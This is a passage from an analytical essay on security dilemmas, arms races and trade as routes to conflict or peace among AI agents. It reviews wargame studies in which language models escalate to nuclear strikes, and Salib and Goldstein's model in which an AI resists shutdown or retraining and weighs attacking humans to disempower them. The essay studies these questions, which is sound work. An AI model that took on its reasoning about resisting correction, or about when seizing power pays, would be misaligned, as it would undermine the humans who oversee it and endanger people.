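Suppose both agents start with a 30% estimate that the other will attack. A's scan raises B's estimate to 45%. B still holds back, but it cuts off A's access. This raises A's estimate to 55%, so A attacks. Neither agent is greedy, and each reacts sensibly to what it sees.

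A third agent makes peace harder to keep. If A faces two others that each independently attack with probability q, and an attack by either does the same damage, peace requires the chance that both hold back, (1 − q)², to be above one half. That means q must be below about 29%, or below about 7% if A faces ten others. A large group can therefore start fighting even if each agent trusts every other agent at least as much as it would in a pair.

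Jervis thinks the harm of being attacked while holding back contributes most to the security dilemma. If a surprise attack left A with −5 instead of 0, A would attack whenever q was above one seventh, or about 14%. If A could restore itself from a backup and end up with 1, the same as in a mutual attack, holding back would never leave it worse off than attacking.

An agent that nobody can hurt may start to exploit others, and they will arm against it. Jervis's ideal is a country that would lose little from a surprise attack but a lot from a lasting breakdown of cooperation. Backups limit what an agent would lose in an attack, but they don't make it depend on cooperation.

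### How slight doubt can spread

In the example above, a 5% chance of attack makes no difference, because both agents hold back whenever the chance is below 50%. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that a chance this small can make everyone arm if agents differ in how readily they arm and none knows how readily the other will.

In one model, two players decide at the same time whether to acquire weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. Suppose each cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. If neither player arms, both get 0. If only one arms, it gains 0.4 minus its cost of arming, and the other loses 10.

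Only players with a cost below 0.4 want to arm whatever the other does, and they make up 5% of the total. The other 95% like it best when nobody arms. But if p is the chance that the other player arms, arming is the better choice for anyone whose cost is below

0.4(1 − p) + 10p.

When p is 5%, this limit is 0.88, and 11% of players have a cost below it. Every player can work this out, so the true chance of facing an armed opponent is at least 11%. That raises the limit to about 1.46, and 18% of players have a cost below that. Repeating this reasoning raises the share to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. Everyone arms, although both players in every pair would have been better off if neither had. In 90% of pairs, neither player would have wanted to arm if they were sure the other would stay unarmed.

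The chain continues only if each step leads more players to arm. If the 5% were as before and everyone else had a cost above 4, nobody else's cost would be below the limit of 0.88, and the arming would stop there. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the fear also can't spread in this way if both players know one player's preferences. So an AI agent that could prove its own reluctance to arm, perhaps by showing its code, might stop the process without learning anything about the other agent.

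Talk can stop it too, though in an odd way. Every player wants the other to stay unarmed, so every player seems to have a reason to claim to be peaceful, and a claim that everyone makes carries no information. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which some players call themselves hawks:

- Players with the lowest costs say "dove" and then arm anyway.
- Players with somewhat higher costs say "hawk".
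- Everyone else says "dove" and stays unarmed if the other player also says "dove".

If both say "hawk", neither arms. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both arm.

Players in the middle accept this because they most want to match the other player, and saying "hawk" removes their doubt about what the other will do. By leaving the group of doves, they also create the gap in costs that stops the chain. With the numbers above, players with costs between about 1.5 and 2.9 call themselves hawks, and the chance that neither side arms rises from zero to 44%. If the gain from arming alone were 0.01 instead of 0.4, that chance would be about 85%.

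The arrangement is weak because the most dangerous players pretend to be doves. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval accord, in which Hitler agreed to keep the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British one without intending to do so.

Fearon found that announcements made without penalty don't change the risk of war, but in his model the two sides are dividing a prize, and each gains by seeming tougher than it is. Here, most players want to stay peaceful if their partner does. Trager (2010) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that even between adversaries, such statements can change beliefs about intentions when a threatened state has options besides backing down or standing firm. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, though, talk is useless, because each side gains by attacking no matter what it believes about the other.

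### Language models that can attack first

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of the same model choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. Any attack ended the game. Games lasted at most ten periods, but in most versions the agents didn't know how long the game would last. There were 320 games, 20 for each combination of four models and four versions of the rules. The table shows how many ended in an attack. The figures for individual models are calculated from the averages and differences Chupilkin reports.

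| | Two agents | Three agents | Two agents, known end | Two agents with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| **All four** | **65%** | **81.3%** | **100%** | **42.5%** |

Chupilkin calls this a security dilemma, but the payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma. According to the instructions, the best outcome is to attack while the other agent does nothing, and the second best is mutual restraint. An agent that felt perfectly safe would still have a reason to attack, so the 65% doesn't measure fear.

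The instructions also leave open whether each peaceful period adds to an agent's payoff. If it does, a long peace may be worth more than one successful attack; otherwise, attacking is better. GPT-5 typically reasoned that an attack would rule out the worst outcome, while Sonnet expected peace to bring a series of second-best outcomes. Part of the gap between 95% and 0% may therefore come from the models reading an unclear rule differently, rather than from one being more hostile.

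Across all the games, 49% of agents attacked when there were two and 62% when there were three. The thresholds of 50% and 29% would predict an increase, though they come from a stag hunt. Even if agents were no more likely to attack, adding a third would raise the number of wars, because there would be one more agent that might attack.

When the agents knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, even Sonnet always went to war. Many agents gave the textbook backward induction argument, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period. The effect was much stronger than in Yao, Chen and Zhang's market game, where Gemini agents that knew when the game would end kept cooperating until the last two rounds. One likely reason is that a single attack ends the game here, so the victim cannot retaliate later.

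Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, but 33 of the 34 wars in the version with messages began in the first period, as did 51 of the 52 wars in the basic version. Pairs that got through the first period nearly always stayed at peace, with or without messages. So the messages themselves can hardly explain why the version with messages had fewer wars. Either the prospect of talking made the agents more peaceful from the start, or the changed instructions did.

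In one game, GPT-5 agents proposed that an agent that wanted to end the peace should announce it one period ahead, so that neither would need to fear a surprise attack, but nothing enforced this rule. In another GPT-5 game, one agent proposed cooperation, and the other replied that attacking was the dominant choice and that it was attacking now.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In a richer experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) let models choose actions from a full escalation ladder. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21.

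Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. They could choose from 30 actions, including eight kinds of concession, a return to pre-crisis positions, conventional warfare, nuclear threats and all-out nuclear war. Accidents could move a nuclear action one to three steps up the escalation ladder, and only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident.

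No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest option they chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which they picked 45 times, or about 7% of the time. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time and more often escalated in turn.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer, happening three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice an accident turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Claude threatened cities in 64% of its games but never went further.

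GPT-5.2 changed most when there was a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against other models, but with one it won six of eight. In a typical game, it went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward when there was no deadline, but it threatened cities when there was one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a set of nuclear strikes on the 19th, just before time ran out. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one.

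### How far the rules produced the hostility

Payne's scoring rewards escalation. After each turn, the side that chose the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the gap in severity, and a lead of 5 points wins the game. Payne describes the territory as zero-sum, and a leader that concedes while the other holds its position automatically loses ground. An adversarial stance is mostly correct under these rules, so we can't tell from the lack of concessions whether these models would also refuse a compromise that would leave both sides better off.

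The briefings also encourage escalation. In the alliance scenario, backing down would lose the leader its allies. In the regime-survival scenario, the briefing mentions the nuclear taboo but adds that "all options must be considered." In the first-strike scenario, intelligence reports claim with high confidence that the opponent is about to launch, and the side that hesitates faces annihilation. A leader that believes this puts the chance of attack close to 100%, far above the 50% at which attacking becomes the better choice in the stag hunt. Gemini deliberately chose nuclear war in this scenario by the fourth turn. It was reacting to a fear that Payne supplied, so the result doesn't show that the models would have become so afraid by themselves.

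The deadlines also make the results hard to interpret. Whoever held more territory at the deadline won, so a leader that was behind on the last turn had nothing to lose by a reckless strike. Most of the scenarios with deadlines also had the most frightening briefings. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the briefings, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the more likely cause.

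Payne's best reply to the objection is that the same briefings led to very different games. In the alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns. This shows that the models differ and that GPT-5.2 often held back where the rules punished it for doing so, but it doesn't show how much hostility would remain without the rules.

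Language models can easily be prompted to play an adversary. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report by NSI, a research institute at George Mason University, an ordinary commercial model played Russia in an Arctic wargame against people from NATO countries and kept up the role well enough to put real pressure on them. This is useful for training officers, but it means that a model's behavior in a wargame with assigned rivals reflects the assigned role at least as much as the model's own tendencies.

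### Single decisions instead of long games

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios with no opponent and no score. It varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times. The model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. These results seem very different from Payne's, where nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both studies.

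Some of the difference arises because each of Payne's games involved many choices. The games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so the two leaders made about 31 choices between them. With a 2% chance of nuclear use at each choice, almost half of such games would include at least one nuclear strike. The rest of the difference probably comes from the scoring, the briefings and an opponent that was also escalating. Jensen and colleagues' questions can't reveal a spiral of escalation, because no opponent responds to the model's move.

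Their study directly measured how much the role matters. The models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, which the models sometimes cited. Alarming language had less effect than the role. Sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike clearly raised the share of nuclear recommendations for only three of the eight models, and by 8 percentage points at most. The language of the prompt can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese, and notes that Payne's games were all in English.

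The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This is a serious problem for drawing conclusions from any one of Payne's games, since a rerun might have gone differently from the second turn on. It matters less for results that hold across all 21 games, such as the absence of concessions.

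### Simple changes that reduce escalation

The first widely cited experiment of this kind came from Rivera and colleagues in 2024. In each run, one model controlled all eight nations, which chose from 27 actions a day for two weeks. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and the one without that training was the worst. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalation and that nuclear strikes were rare.

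In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the neutral version of this wargame to see whether an ordinary user could calm the agents down. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, as a hard case. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
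|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| 50 words of advice on escalation | – | 8% |
| Reflect on balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature of 0.01 instead of 1 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Reflect on ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Lowering it makes the model choose its most likely answers more often, so it helps when escalation is an unlikely answer. A model whose most likely answer was to attack would presumably attack more reliably at a low temperature. The instruction to reflect is more promising. There were no nuclear strikes in ten runs with it, but they had been rare without it, at 0.08 per nation in each run.

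Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because it tested one small model and didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims. More importantly, all eight nations got the calming instruction at once. When every nation is less likely to attack, each is safer holding back, so the benefits reinforce each other. If only one agent gets the instruction, it may fare more like GPT-5.2 in Payne's games without deadlines, where its opponents learned that they could escalate without much risk. Agents with different owners would need a way to check that the others had received the instruction too.

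### Whether newer models behave differently

None of these studies tested the more capable models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released by late 2026. Even the August 2026 benchmark used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The exact rates are therefore out of date, and so is any ranking of the companies' models by aggression.

The tests differ too much to show that models have become more restrained. Rivera and colleagues' models escalated in 2024, and the benchmark's models almost never chose nuclear use in 2026, but Payne's models, which were about as new as the benchmark's, used nuclear weapons in nearly every game. Capability doesn't seem to determine whether a model escalates. Some of the restraint in these studies probably comes from training on human feedback, as Payne suggests for GPT-5.2, and developers could strengthen or weaken that restraint in the next model.

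The experiments also largely fail to test the security dilemma. Chupilkin's agents had a reason to attack even if they felt safe, and Payne's were competing for territory. A better test would use payoffs like 4, 3, 1 and 0, where peace is best for both, and vary how likely the other agent is to attack. A model that attacked even when that chance was 10% would have either misjudged the game or taken the adversarial stance.

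## Whether mutual benefit lowers the risk of conflict

Two agents that trade with each other have more to lose by fighting than two that keep apart. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that "peace is the natural effect of trade", since one side has an interest in buying and the other in selling (quoted in Polachek, 2007, *How trade affects international interactions*).

In the earlier bargaining example, A and B want a prize worth 1, and a fight is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B. Suppose they also have trade worth 0.1 to each, which a fight would end. A now prefers any share above 0.4 to fighting, because 0.4 of the prize plus 0.1 from trade equals the 0.5 a fight is worth to it. B can let A have up to 0.85, because the remaining 0.15 plus 0.1 from trade equals 0.25. The bargaining range for A's share grows from 0.5–0.75 to 0.4–0.85.

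Trade helps prevent a fight only if it weakens one of the obstacles to a settlement. Widening the range of possible settlements isn't enough, since two agents that know the range could have settled within the narrower one. In the earlier private-information example, A didn't know whether fighting would cost B 0.05 or 0.25, so it demanded 0.85 and fought half the time. With trade included, A's choice looks like this.

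| A's demand | If B's cost is low | If B's cost is high | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | B accepts, A gets 0.85 | B accepts, A gets 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | B fights, A gets 0.5 | B accepts, A gets 1.05 | 0.775 |

A now does better with the safe demand, and they never fight. Anything above 0.025 for each side would have been enough.

### Why trade may invite bigger demands

Trade makes A more careful, but it also raises A's safe demand from 0.65 to 0.75, because A knows B has more to lose. Morrow (1999) objects in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?* that if trade makes one side less willing to fight, the other side can push harder, so the overall effect on escalation is uncertain.

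*Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001) illustrates a similar objection with a numerical example. Two states with equal chances of winning compete for $100. War costs A $20 and costs B anything from $0 to $40, and only B knows its own cost. A offers B $30, and B fights if its cost is below $20, which happens half the time. If peace also brings each side $10 from trade, A cuts its offer to $20, since B's gain from trade makes up the difference. B still fights if its cost is below $20, so the risk of war remains 50%.

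This result depends on A aiming its offer at the average opponent, which isn't A's best policy. Without trade, A would do better by offering $40, which earns it $52.50 on average, compared with $50 for the lower offer. B would then fight only a quarter of the time. With trade, $40 is still A's best offer, but every type of B accepts it, so the risk of war falls from 25% to zero. If only one state, either A or B, gained $10 from trade, the risk would fall to 12.5%.

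Morrow's worry is more serious when A can't tell how much B values the trade. Suppose A knows that fighting would do B 0.05 of harm, so it demands 0.65 of the prize and B accepts. Then they begin to trade. The trade is worth nothing to A and either 0 or 0.2 to B, and A thinks the two equally likely. B will now accept a demand of up to 0.65 if the trade is worth 0 to it, and up to 0.85 if the trade is worth 0.2. A takes the risk of demanding 0.85, and they fight half the time, though without the trade they would not have fought. If A gained more than 0.05 from the trade, it would go back to the safe demand of 0.65.

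Trade could also be so valuable to B that B would concede the whole prize to keep trading. Gartzke and colleagues think this happens mostly in minor disputes, because losing a trading partner is rarely as bad as losing a major war.

### Breaking off trade as a signal

Gartzke and colleagues argue that economic ties reduce the risk of conflict mainly by giving the two sides something to sacrifice. An agent that would back down can claim to be ready to fight as easily as one that is. But suppose B can break off the trade before A makes its demand. B loses little by doing so if it expects to fight, because fighting would end the trade anyway, but if it would have backed down, it gives up trade it could have kept. A can therefore treat the break as evidence that B is willing to fight, and offer better terms before anyone attacks.

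The sacrifice has to be large compared with what a bluffer could gain, or it shouldn't convince A. In the example with two possible costs, a high-cost B could reduce A's demand by 0.2 by passing for a low-cost one. It would give up trade worth 0.1 for that, so a sacrifice of that size shouldn't convince A.

Gartzke and colleagues offer two cases. In 1911 France sent troops to the Moroccan city of Fez, and Germany demanded compensation. When talks broke down, France and Britain began withdrawing funds from German banks. The resulting financial crisis threatened Germany's currency, and Germany conceded in November. In 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, the United States started selling pounds and threatened to block Britain's access to its reserves at the International Monetary Fund. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day.

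Punishment could explain both cases equally well. The withdrawals hurt Germany and the currency sales hurt Britain, so each had a reason to give in even if it learned nothing about its opponent's resolve. Financial ties also didn't stop Germany, France and Britain from going to war in 1914.

### The record of trade and war

The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that countries that trade more with each other have fewer militarised disputes, which include threats and displays of force as well as wars. According to Gartzke and colleagues' summary, trade did more to reduce conflict between neighbouring countries than democracy, economic growth or alliances.

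In *Economic Interdependence*, Barbieri (1996) found that trade ties made conflict more likely between 1870 and 1938. The data cover 14,341 pair-years (one pair of countries in one year), with 270 disputes (about 2% of pair-years) and 14 wars (about 0.1%). With so few wars, the results are better evidence about lesser disputes than about wars. Oneal and Russett replied that trade goes with more conflict only among non-neighbouring pairs without a major power, which have little opportunity to fight. Gartzke and colleagues suspect that Barbieri's way of measuring interdependence produced the result.

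Most studies favour Oneal and Russett's side. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, read the literature review in *Globalization and Peace* (Schneider and Barbieri, 1999) as showing that about twice as many studies link trade with peace as with conflict. Such a count can mislead, because studies that use the same records can share the same mistakes.

A more basic difficulty is that companies avoid places where they expect a war, so peaceful pairs of countries would trade more even if trade did nothing to keep the peace. In *Make Trade Not War?*, Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) tried to correct for this with several methods, including instrumental variables, which isolate changes in trade whose causes are unrelated to conflict. Using data on conflicts from 1950 to 2000, they found that two countries that trade more with each other are less likely to escalate a dispute,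 but that countries more open to trade with the whole world are more likely to go to war. They call the effect of trade "surprisingly large" for countries that are close together.

They explain the contrast by saying that a country with many trading partners can replace any one of them, so it loses less from a war with that partner. In the example with the prize, suppose A and B can each replace the other with a third agent and recover 0.08 of the 0.1 they gain from trade. Each then loses only 0.02 in trade if they fight, which is below the 0.025 needed to make A careful, so A goes back to the risky demand. Having other partners protects an agent from being cheated, as in the earlier bike example, but it also means the agent loses less from a fight.

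A test by Gartzke and colleagues, which covers 1951 to 1985 and 622 pair-years in which a dispute began, suggests that trade may not be the most important tie. Financial and monetary links mostly had a clear association with peace, while the usual measures of trade had a weak one or none. Gartzke and colleagues also cite evidence that countries often keep trading with the enemy during a war. Where that happens, war does not cause the loss of trade that is supposed to deter it.

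Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment that can show cause and effect, at least for attitudes. Researchers gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks, and these people became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. It is unclear whether this would apply to AI agents, because a financial stake may have changed how people felt about the other side as well as what they stood to lose.

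### Gains that last and that each side can keep

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders respond to the trade they expect, not the trade they have now. A country that depends on imports and expects its supplier to cut them off has a reason to seize what it needs. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after it lost access to American oil.

The bargaining example gives a similar result. Suppose the trade is worth 0.01 a month to each agent. If both expect it to last ten more months, each would lose 0.1 in trade from a fight, and A makes the safe demand. If both expect it to last only two, each would lose 0.02, and A takes the risk, although this month's trade is the same in both cases.

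Lasting gains may still not prevent conflict if one side is becoming stronger. In the earlier two-period example, A attacked because fighting was worth 1.5 to it and waiting at most 1.3. A would still attack if trade gave it another 0.15 in each period. In the second period A could get only 0.3 by fighting, so B would lower its offer until A's share of the prize and its trade gain together were worth 0.3, in effect taking A's later trade gain for itself. Waiting would then be worth at most 1 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 1.45. If A could be sure of keeping its later 0.15, waiting would be worth up to 1.6 and A would wait.

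Trade is most likely to prevent a fight when it is valuable to both sides, hard to replace and likely to continue, and when neither side can use bargaining to take the other's share of the gains.

### Contract and property rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, propose protecting an AI's share by law. Their model concerns people and AIs that have different goals from people, can plan strategically, and are powerful enough that neither side could be sure of winning a fight. The law currently treats an AI as its developer's property. A developer has good reason to shut down or retrain an AI with different goals, and the AI has good reason to resist. In the model, each side can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other.

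| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict between people and an AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack. They acknowledge that the situation could instead be a stag hunt or a game of chicken, but they choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

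A ban on deleting AIs might help a little. Suppose people may still make the AI work for them but must treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to rebelling, which would bring it 1,000. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement could work, because people would have to leave the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 for themselves, which adds up to more than 3,999. The AI may also doubt that people will respect a right that only leaves them worse off.

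Salib and Goldstein therefore turn to trade, which benefits both sides. A contract not to fight would be worthless, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. Without a contract, each bargain is a prisoner's dilemma in which a party gets 5 if it alone breaks the deal, 3 if both keep it, 1 if both break it and 0 if only the other breaks it. With a contract, a party that breaks the deal has to pay damages and ends up with 2, so both prefer to keep it and get 3.

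The AI would also need the right to own property and to sue anyone who damages it, because otherwise people could take whatever it earned. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it arrested. Foreigners who had lent to those merchants couldn't get their money back, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants.

If each side gains 3 per trade, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful surprise attack. As Salib and Goldstein point out, this turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium.

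The trust required in the stag hunt depends on how many trades the two sides expect. Suppose the other side will either attack at the start or never attack.

| Expected trades | Total gain for each side | Trading is better if the chance of attack is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 87.5% |

At 1,667 trades, peace is possible but extremely fragile, and it becomes much safer with a few hundred more. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights before AIs are dangerous. Choosing to trade with such weak AIs would be a sign of good intentions, because people would be giving up the chance to exploit them.

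The model ignores discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the players are patient enough. If the first trade is worth 3 and each later trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from an attack. For trade to be worth more than an attack, each trade must be worth more than 0.9994 times the one before. With one trade a day, the players must value a gain at most about 20% less if it comes a year later. With thousands of trades a day, impatience hardly matters, but even a small daily chance that relations will break down still does.

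### A partner that soon needs nothing

The model gives less reason to expect peace if one side needs the other less over time. Suppose trade makes lasting peace worth 6,000 to people but only 4,000 to the AI, and the AI can get 5,000 from a surprise attack. The AI then attacks whatever people do. People know this and attack too, although they would have preferred to keep trading.

The figure of 1,667 trades also depends on the model's assumption that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker would probably keep most of its earlier gains. Only future trades would then deter it, and at least 1,667 of them would always have to remain.

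Suppose both sides know that people will be useful to the AI for exactly 10,000 more trades. After 8,334 trades, the rest are worth less to the AI than the 5,000 it would get by attacking, so it attacks. Because both sides can foresee this, backward induction implies that the peace fails at the start. If nobody knows when people will stop being useful, the peace may last longer, but each side has to watch for signs that the end is near. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids the problem of shifting power because it benefits both sides, but this holds only while both expect the benefits to continue.

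One argument is that people may remain useful to AIs for a long time because of comparative advantage. Suppose Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she hires Betty. An AI that is better than people at everything might likewise pay them to maintain its servers, freeing its computing power for something more valuable.

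Salib and Goldstein note that whether an AI gains from working with people depends on which resource it is short of. An AI that is short of specialised AI chips can gain by hiring people, because people don't need those chips to live. But people need energy, so an AI that is short of energy, and uses less of it than a person would for the same job, does better to work alone and take the energy for itself.

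Comparative advantage also shows only that trade is better than no dealings, not that it is better than taking everything. Suppose a technician saves an AI $100 a day in computing time, after wages, while the AI could earn $30 a day from the land and power that support the technician. Trade is then better for the AI even if it could take the land and power without any losses. If it could earn $150 a day from them, it would still gain from trade, but only the losses it would suffer in a fight would deter it from taking them.

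Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would not restrain an AI that needed nothing from people and could defeat them while losing almost nothing. They recognise that an AI could use its earnings to reach that position, so they suggest making the rights conditional on duties, such as not improving its own abilities without human oversight. People could also keep a system ready to cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which would hurt the AI more than it hurt them. These measures would make fighting more damaging to the AI without making people more useful to it, so preventing conflict would depend more on them as the gains from trade shrank.

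### What carries over to trade between AIs

Most AI agents already have much of what Salib and Goldstein propose, because they trade on behalf of people and companies that can own property and sign contracts. Conflicts between these agents are also usually too small to stop courts from working. Two companies could therefore enforce an agreement that their agents won't attack each other's systems, which the humans and AIs in Salib and Goldstein's model couldn't do.

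Speed helps here, as in other repeated dealings, because 1,667 trades take only about 28 minutes at one trade per second. But agents tend to be easy to replace. A buyer's agent that can find another seller in a second loses almost nothing by falling out with the first, and a new model may suddenly make a long-standing partner obsolete. The finding about countries with many trading partners suggests that a busy market of interchangeable agents may have more disputes between particular pairs than a market where partners depend on each other. Two agents that have combined their data or built a shared system would lose more from a conflict, since neither could quickly replace what the other provides.

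Trade among AIs could also weaken the protection that trade gives people. If an AI can hire other AIs to maintain its servers, it loses less by fighting the people who used to do the job.

Experiments with language models could test some of this. Chupilkin, whose agents could only attack or do nothing, lists economic interdependence as one feature that similar experiments could add. In a simple test, a model would play A in the example with two possible costs, while researchers raised each side's gains from trade from 0 to 0.1. A model that maximises its average payoff should switch from the risky demand to the safe one when the gains are just above 0.025. The researchers could then give all the gains to B, to see whether the model demands more when only B has gains to lose.

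## When goals are too opposed for compromise

Trade helps agents that need something from each other, but some agents want futures that can't both exist. Suppose agent A wants a valley to stay wild and agent B wants to flood it. Neither can have its ideal future unless the other fails, but they don't necessarily have to fight, because neither can simply choose its ideal. Each has to compare what it could get from a settlement with what it would get, on average, from a fight it might lose.

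### Ends, plans and mistaken beliefs

Only some disputes over the valley involve incompatible ends. If B just wants drinking water for a town, the agents' plans conflict but their ends may not, because B could build its reservoir somewhere else. If B just wants to survey the valley, the agents are in conflict only because A wrongly assumes that a dam will follow.

People often make mistakes like A's. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton note in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that human negotiators often make a "fixed-pie error", overestimating how far one side's gain is the other's loss. An AI that learned to negotiate from human examples might make the same error.

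Better information can correct a mistaken belief, and searching for other sites can resolve a conflict between plans. Incompatible goals are harder to reconcile, but both agents may still prefer some compromise to a fight. For example, they might both prefer flooding the lower half of the valley to a fight that poisons the river.

### Splitting, fighting and drawing lots

Whether a middle outcome is good enough for an agent depends on how its payoff grows with its share of the resources. In each of three hypothetical pairs, two equally strong agents both want all the land in a region, which we count as 1.

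- The first pair value a share at its square root, so each extra hectare matters less than the one before.
- The second pair value a share in proportion to its size.
- The third pair value a share at its square, so each extra hectare matters more than the one before.

Each pair of agents can split the land evenly, fight for it or toss a coin for all of it. In a fight, each agent has a 50% chance of winning, and the fight destroys a fraction d of the land's value. If u(r) is the value of a share r, an even split is worth u(½) to each agent, a fight is worth ½u(1 − d) and a coin toss is worth ½u(1). The table shows the results when a fight destroys a fifth of the land's value.

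| Value of a share r | Even split | Fight | Coin toss for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| √r | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| r | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| r² | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The first two pairs prefer an even split to a fight, however little the fight destroys. The third pair prefer fighting to splitting if ½(1 − d)² is more than ¼, which means d is below about 29%. But opposed goals don't force even this pair to fight, because all three pairs prefer the coin toss, which gives them the same chance of winning a larger prize.

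They do need some way to make the loser accept the result. After the toss, the loser has nothing, and a fight would still be worth 0.45, 0.40 or 0.32 to it. Powell compares the problem to arbitration. Two companies in a contract dispute can save legal fees by letting an arbitrator decide, but this doesn't help much if the loser can still go to court.

The agents might try to make the deal easier to enforce by holding many small tosses, so that neither has much to lose by accepting any one result. This doesn't work well for the third pair, because the wins and losses average out close to an even split. With n tosses for equal parts of the land, each agent's average payoff is ¼ + 1/(4n), which is 0.50 for one toss, 0.31 for four and 0.2525 for a hundred. If a fight is worth 0.32, the third pair can use at most three tosses.

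Overconfidence can still prevent a deal, as in the earlier example where each side was sure it would win. If each agent believes it has an 80% chance of winning, even the first pair value a fight at 0.72, slightly more than they value an even split.

### Indivisible prizes

The same reasoning applies to a prize that the agents can't divide. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two countries want the same holy site, and they could draw lots for it if something bound the loser to accept the result.

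Indivisibility may also result partly from how people argue. Powell describes work by two other political scientists. Goddard argues that territory comes to seem indivisible because of how the parties justify their claims to it during bargaining. Hassner argues that people come to see disputed land as indivisible as the dispute drags on. If they are right, two agents that begin by claiming an absolute right to a server may find it harder to share than two that begin by comparing schedules.

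### The compromise curve

Deals are often better than an even split or a coin toss because the two sides care about different parts of what they are dividing. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to prevent suffering in the wild, even if this means removing most habitats. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0 and has a 50% chance of winning, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

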